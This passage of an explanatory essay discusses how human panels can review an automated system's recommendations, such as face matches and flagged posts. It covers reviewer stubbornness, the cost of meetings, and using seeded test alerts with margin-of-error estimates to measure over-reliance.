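Berger and colleagues found that people often stuck to their first answers, rejecting about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. This stubbornness was also useful, because it led them to reject four-fifths of the wrong advice. A panel whose main job is to catch the machine's errors should probably accept some stubbornness, while one that mainly needs to be right as often as possible should worry more about it.

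The FBI's inspectors and Berger and colleagues both propose passing a disputed case to someone who has not yet judged it. The new reviewer is not committed to an earlier answer, but also lacks the first reviewer's resistance to the machine's mistakes. An organisation could limit this loss by giving the new reviewer the first reviewer's reason without saying who gave it, although the new judgment would then no longer be fully independent.

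The procedure also takes time, because three people must study each case alone, record two verdicts each and then meet. A panel could skip the meeting when all three first verdicts match the machine's answer. If the reviewers and the machine were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the panel would skip about 66% of meetings. With the weaker reviewers and machine in the earlier calculation, it would skip only 28%, and about 2% of the decisions made without a meeting would be wrong.

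For a queue of thousands of posts, even that is too much work. The organisation could use the full procedure for a random sample and for decisions that are hard to reverse, while single reviewers handle the rest. The sample would at least show how often a more careful review would have led to a different answer.

### Measuring over-reliance with test alerts

To measure how much a panel over-relies on the machine, an organisation must know which of the machine's recommendations were wrong. With test alerts, also called seeded alerts, it knows this in advance.

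A reliable figure can take months to collect. If a panel confirms 30 of 100 false test alerts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. With only 20 test alerts, it would be about 20 points. A panel that reviewed 200 alerts a week, including five false test alerts, would need 20 weeks to reach 100. The organisation should also include true test alerts, because without them it can't measure under-reliance, and a member who rejected every alert would get a perfect score.

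The tests also change how reviewers behave, which is what they are meant to measure. If 20 of those 200 weekly alerts are false, adding five false test alerts raises the share of false alerts from 10% to about 12%, which gives reviewers slightly more reason to be suspicious. Telling them that the queue contains tests will probably make them more careful too, which is welcome as long as they can't recognise the tests and save their effort for those. Someone must also withdraw each test alert before it leads to a police stop or a worrying letter to a patient.

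Finding suitable false alerts may be the hardest part. An organisation can reuse its past mistakes, but it knows only about those it discovered, which were probably easier to spot than the rest. A panel tested only on them would look better at catching errors than it is. The FBI's inspectors faced a similar difficulty. One of their consultants warned that prints close enough to make a challenging decoy are rare. For face matches, an organisation could use photographs of different people whom the software scores as highly similar, provided it has confirmed their identities in some other way.
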